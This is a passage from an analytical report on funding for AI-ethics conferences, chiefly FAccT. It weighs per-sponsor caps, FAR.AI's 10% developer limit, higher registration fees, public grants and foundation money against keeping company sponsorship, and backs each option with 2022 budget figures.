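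65,000 / (4 × 65,000 + 65,000) = 20%,

where the second 65,000 in the denominator is the total from the six smaller sponsors.

Under a 20% cap, five AI companies could still supply all of the sponsorship. The cap would protect FAccT from one demanding company, but not from interests that all the companies share, such as limiting their liability. To address this, the reviewers separately proposed quotas for different kinds of funder. Ideally, they wrote, industry would give less than everyone else combined, though they thought this might take years or prove impossible. In 2022, foundations gave $105,000 and companies gave $260,000, so companies would have had to give less than $105,000.

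Medical schools have set looser limits. Community Catalyst reports that Harvard Medical School let a single company fund up to half of a course's budget, so two companies could have funded the whole course. Stanford banned company funding of individual courses but accepted money for broad fields, such as surgery, through a central pool.

FAR.AI, the non-profit behind the Alignment Workshops, has a much stricter limit, capping income from all for-profit AI developers combined at 10% of its total annual revenue. The cap includes money from charities that act on a developer's behalf. Under the same rule, FAccT could not have accepted both DeepMind and Amazon as sponsors in 2022, because their combined $150,000 was 19% of its income.

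The 10% limit applies to the whole organisation, not to each workshop. A group with $10 million a year could take $1 million from developers, more than FAccT's entire budget in 2022, and spend it all on one meeting. The rule does not limit money from foundations. FAR.AI can follow it more easily than most conferences could, because philanthropists already pay for most of its work. As with FAccT's proposed cap, nobody has published a test of whether the limit affects which risks people discuss.

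### Replacing the money with fees

If FAccT had refused all company money in 2022 and charged participants instead, it would have needed

(187,000 + 260,000) / 187,000 ≈ 2.4

times as much income from registration fees. That assumes the same number of people would have come. If a fifth of them had stayed away, each remaining participant would have had to pay about three times as much.

| Option, at 2022 prices | Income needed from fees | Multiple of actual fees |
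|---|---|---|
| Fees cover the essentials and sponsors pay for extras | $336,500 | 1.8 |
| No company money | $447,000 | 2.4 |
| No company money and no special ACM grant | $670,000 | 3.6 |
| No sponsors at all and no special ACM grant | $775,000 | 4.1 |

The first option is close to one that Barocas and Hildebrandt recommended. They wanted the conference to plan as if fees had to cover every essential cost, so that losing a sponsor could never force it to cancel. Sponsors would then pay only for things the conference could scale back, which is a good compromise if the conference can afford it. But some of the people the travel grants are meant to help would have to pay higher fees.

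FAccT could charge company employees more, but not enough to replace its sponsorship. If they had paid a fifth of the fees in 2022, or $37,400, they would have had to pay about eight times as much to replace $260,000 in sponsorship. The reviewers also worried that high fees would keep industry researchers away, since several past sponsors had recently laid off staff and cut their spending on conferences.

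Alternatively, the conference could spend less. Its travel support, accessibility grants, diversity scholars programme and community keynote cost $270,000 in 2022, almost the same amount as it received from companies. Cutting them would have balanced the budget without raising fees, but it would have hurt the participants least able to pay their own way.

### Public money and foundations

Public money would avoid dependence on companies, but conferences get little of it. FAccT had no government sponsor in 2022, and to replace its company money it would have needed at least 11 gifts of the size the US National Science Foundation typically makes. Governments also have their own views about AI and want to promote their national industries.

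Foundations are the more realistic replacement. They would have had to give about three and a half times as much as they did to cover all of FAccT's 2022 sponsorship. The conference had only three foundation sponsors that year, and a 20% cap per sponsor can't work with fewer than five sponsors. A conference that turned to foundations alone could therefore rely more heavily on each of them.

Some foundations' money comes from the same industry. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, set up Luminate, FAccT's largest foundation sponsor in 2022. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, which funds FAR.AI. A donor who made a fortune in technology doesn't necessarily want to protect technology companies, and may well fund criticism of them. But donors choose what to support, and Barocas and Hildebrandt describe foundations as "rarely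 fully independent and never democratically governed".

Foundations may have stronger views than companies about which risks matter. A company that sponsors a conference to recruit engineers may not care what speakers say about extinction. The Future of Life Institute, which gave a $1.95 million grant to the association behind the IASEAI conferences, exists partly to influence that debate. Nobody seems to have measured whether foundation money shifts the topics of AI conferences, and it would be a mistake to assume that it doesn't.

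Mixing funders broadens the range of risks discussed only if the funders have different priorities. A foundation devoted to preventing human extinction and a company that prefers risks with a technical fix might both welcome more talks on alignment but decline to pay for one on wrongful arrests.

Foundation money is also limited. Barocas and Hildebrandt argue that an academic conference may have a duty not to compete for it with civil society groups that work directly with people harmed by AI and have no access to industry money. Foundations require so many reports that the reviewers recommended appointing more sponsorship chairs if the conference came to depend on foundation money.

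### The case for keeping company money

The best argument for company sponsorship is that it helps students and activists attend, including some who criticise the sponsors. Without that money, the programme could become more or less critical, depending on how the conference replaced it and how much influence the sponsors had.

Companies might also respond to a ban by spending the money on their own events, where no firewall applies. Defenders of commercial support in medicine made this argument, and the evening programmes at the psychiatrists' meeting are some evidence for it. AI companies could do this through the workshops and receptions they already run.

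Barocas and Hildebrandt add that sponsors may take more interest in research from conferences they support and so be more likely to act on it. This benefit is speculative, because a company can read a conference's papers without sponsoring it.

They also describe sponsorship as a tax on the companies that may be doing most to cause the problems the conference studies. They would prefer real taxes, distributed by democratically governed public bodies, but doubt that many countries will do this. The comparison is fair in that sponsorship moves money from rich companies to people who study the harm those companies may cause. But sponsorship is voluntary, so a company can choose what to fund and stop if it disliked last year's programme.
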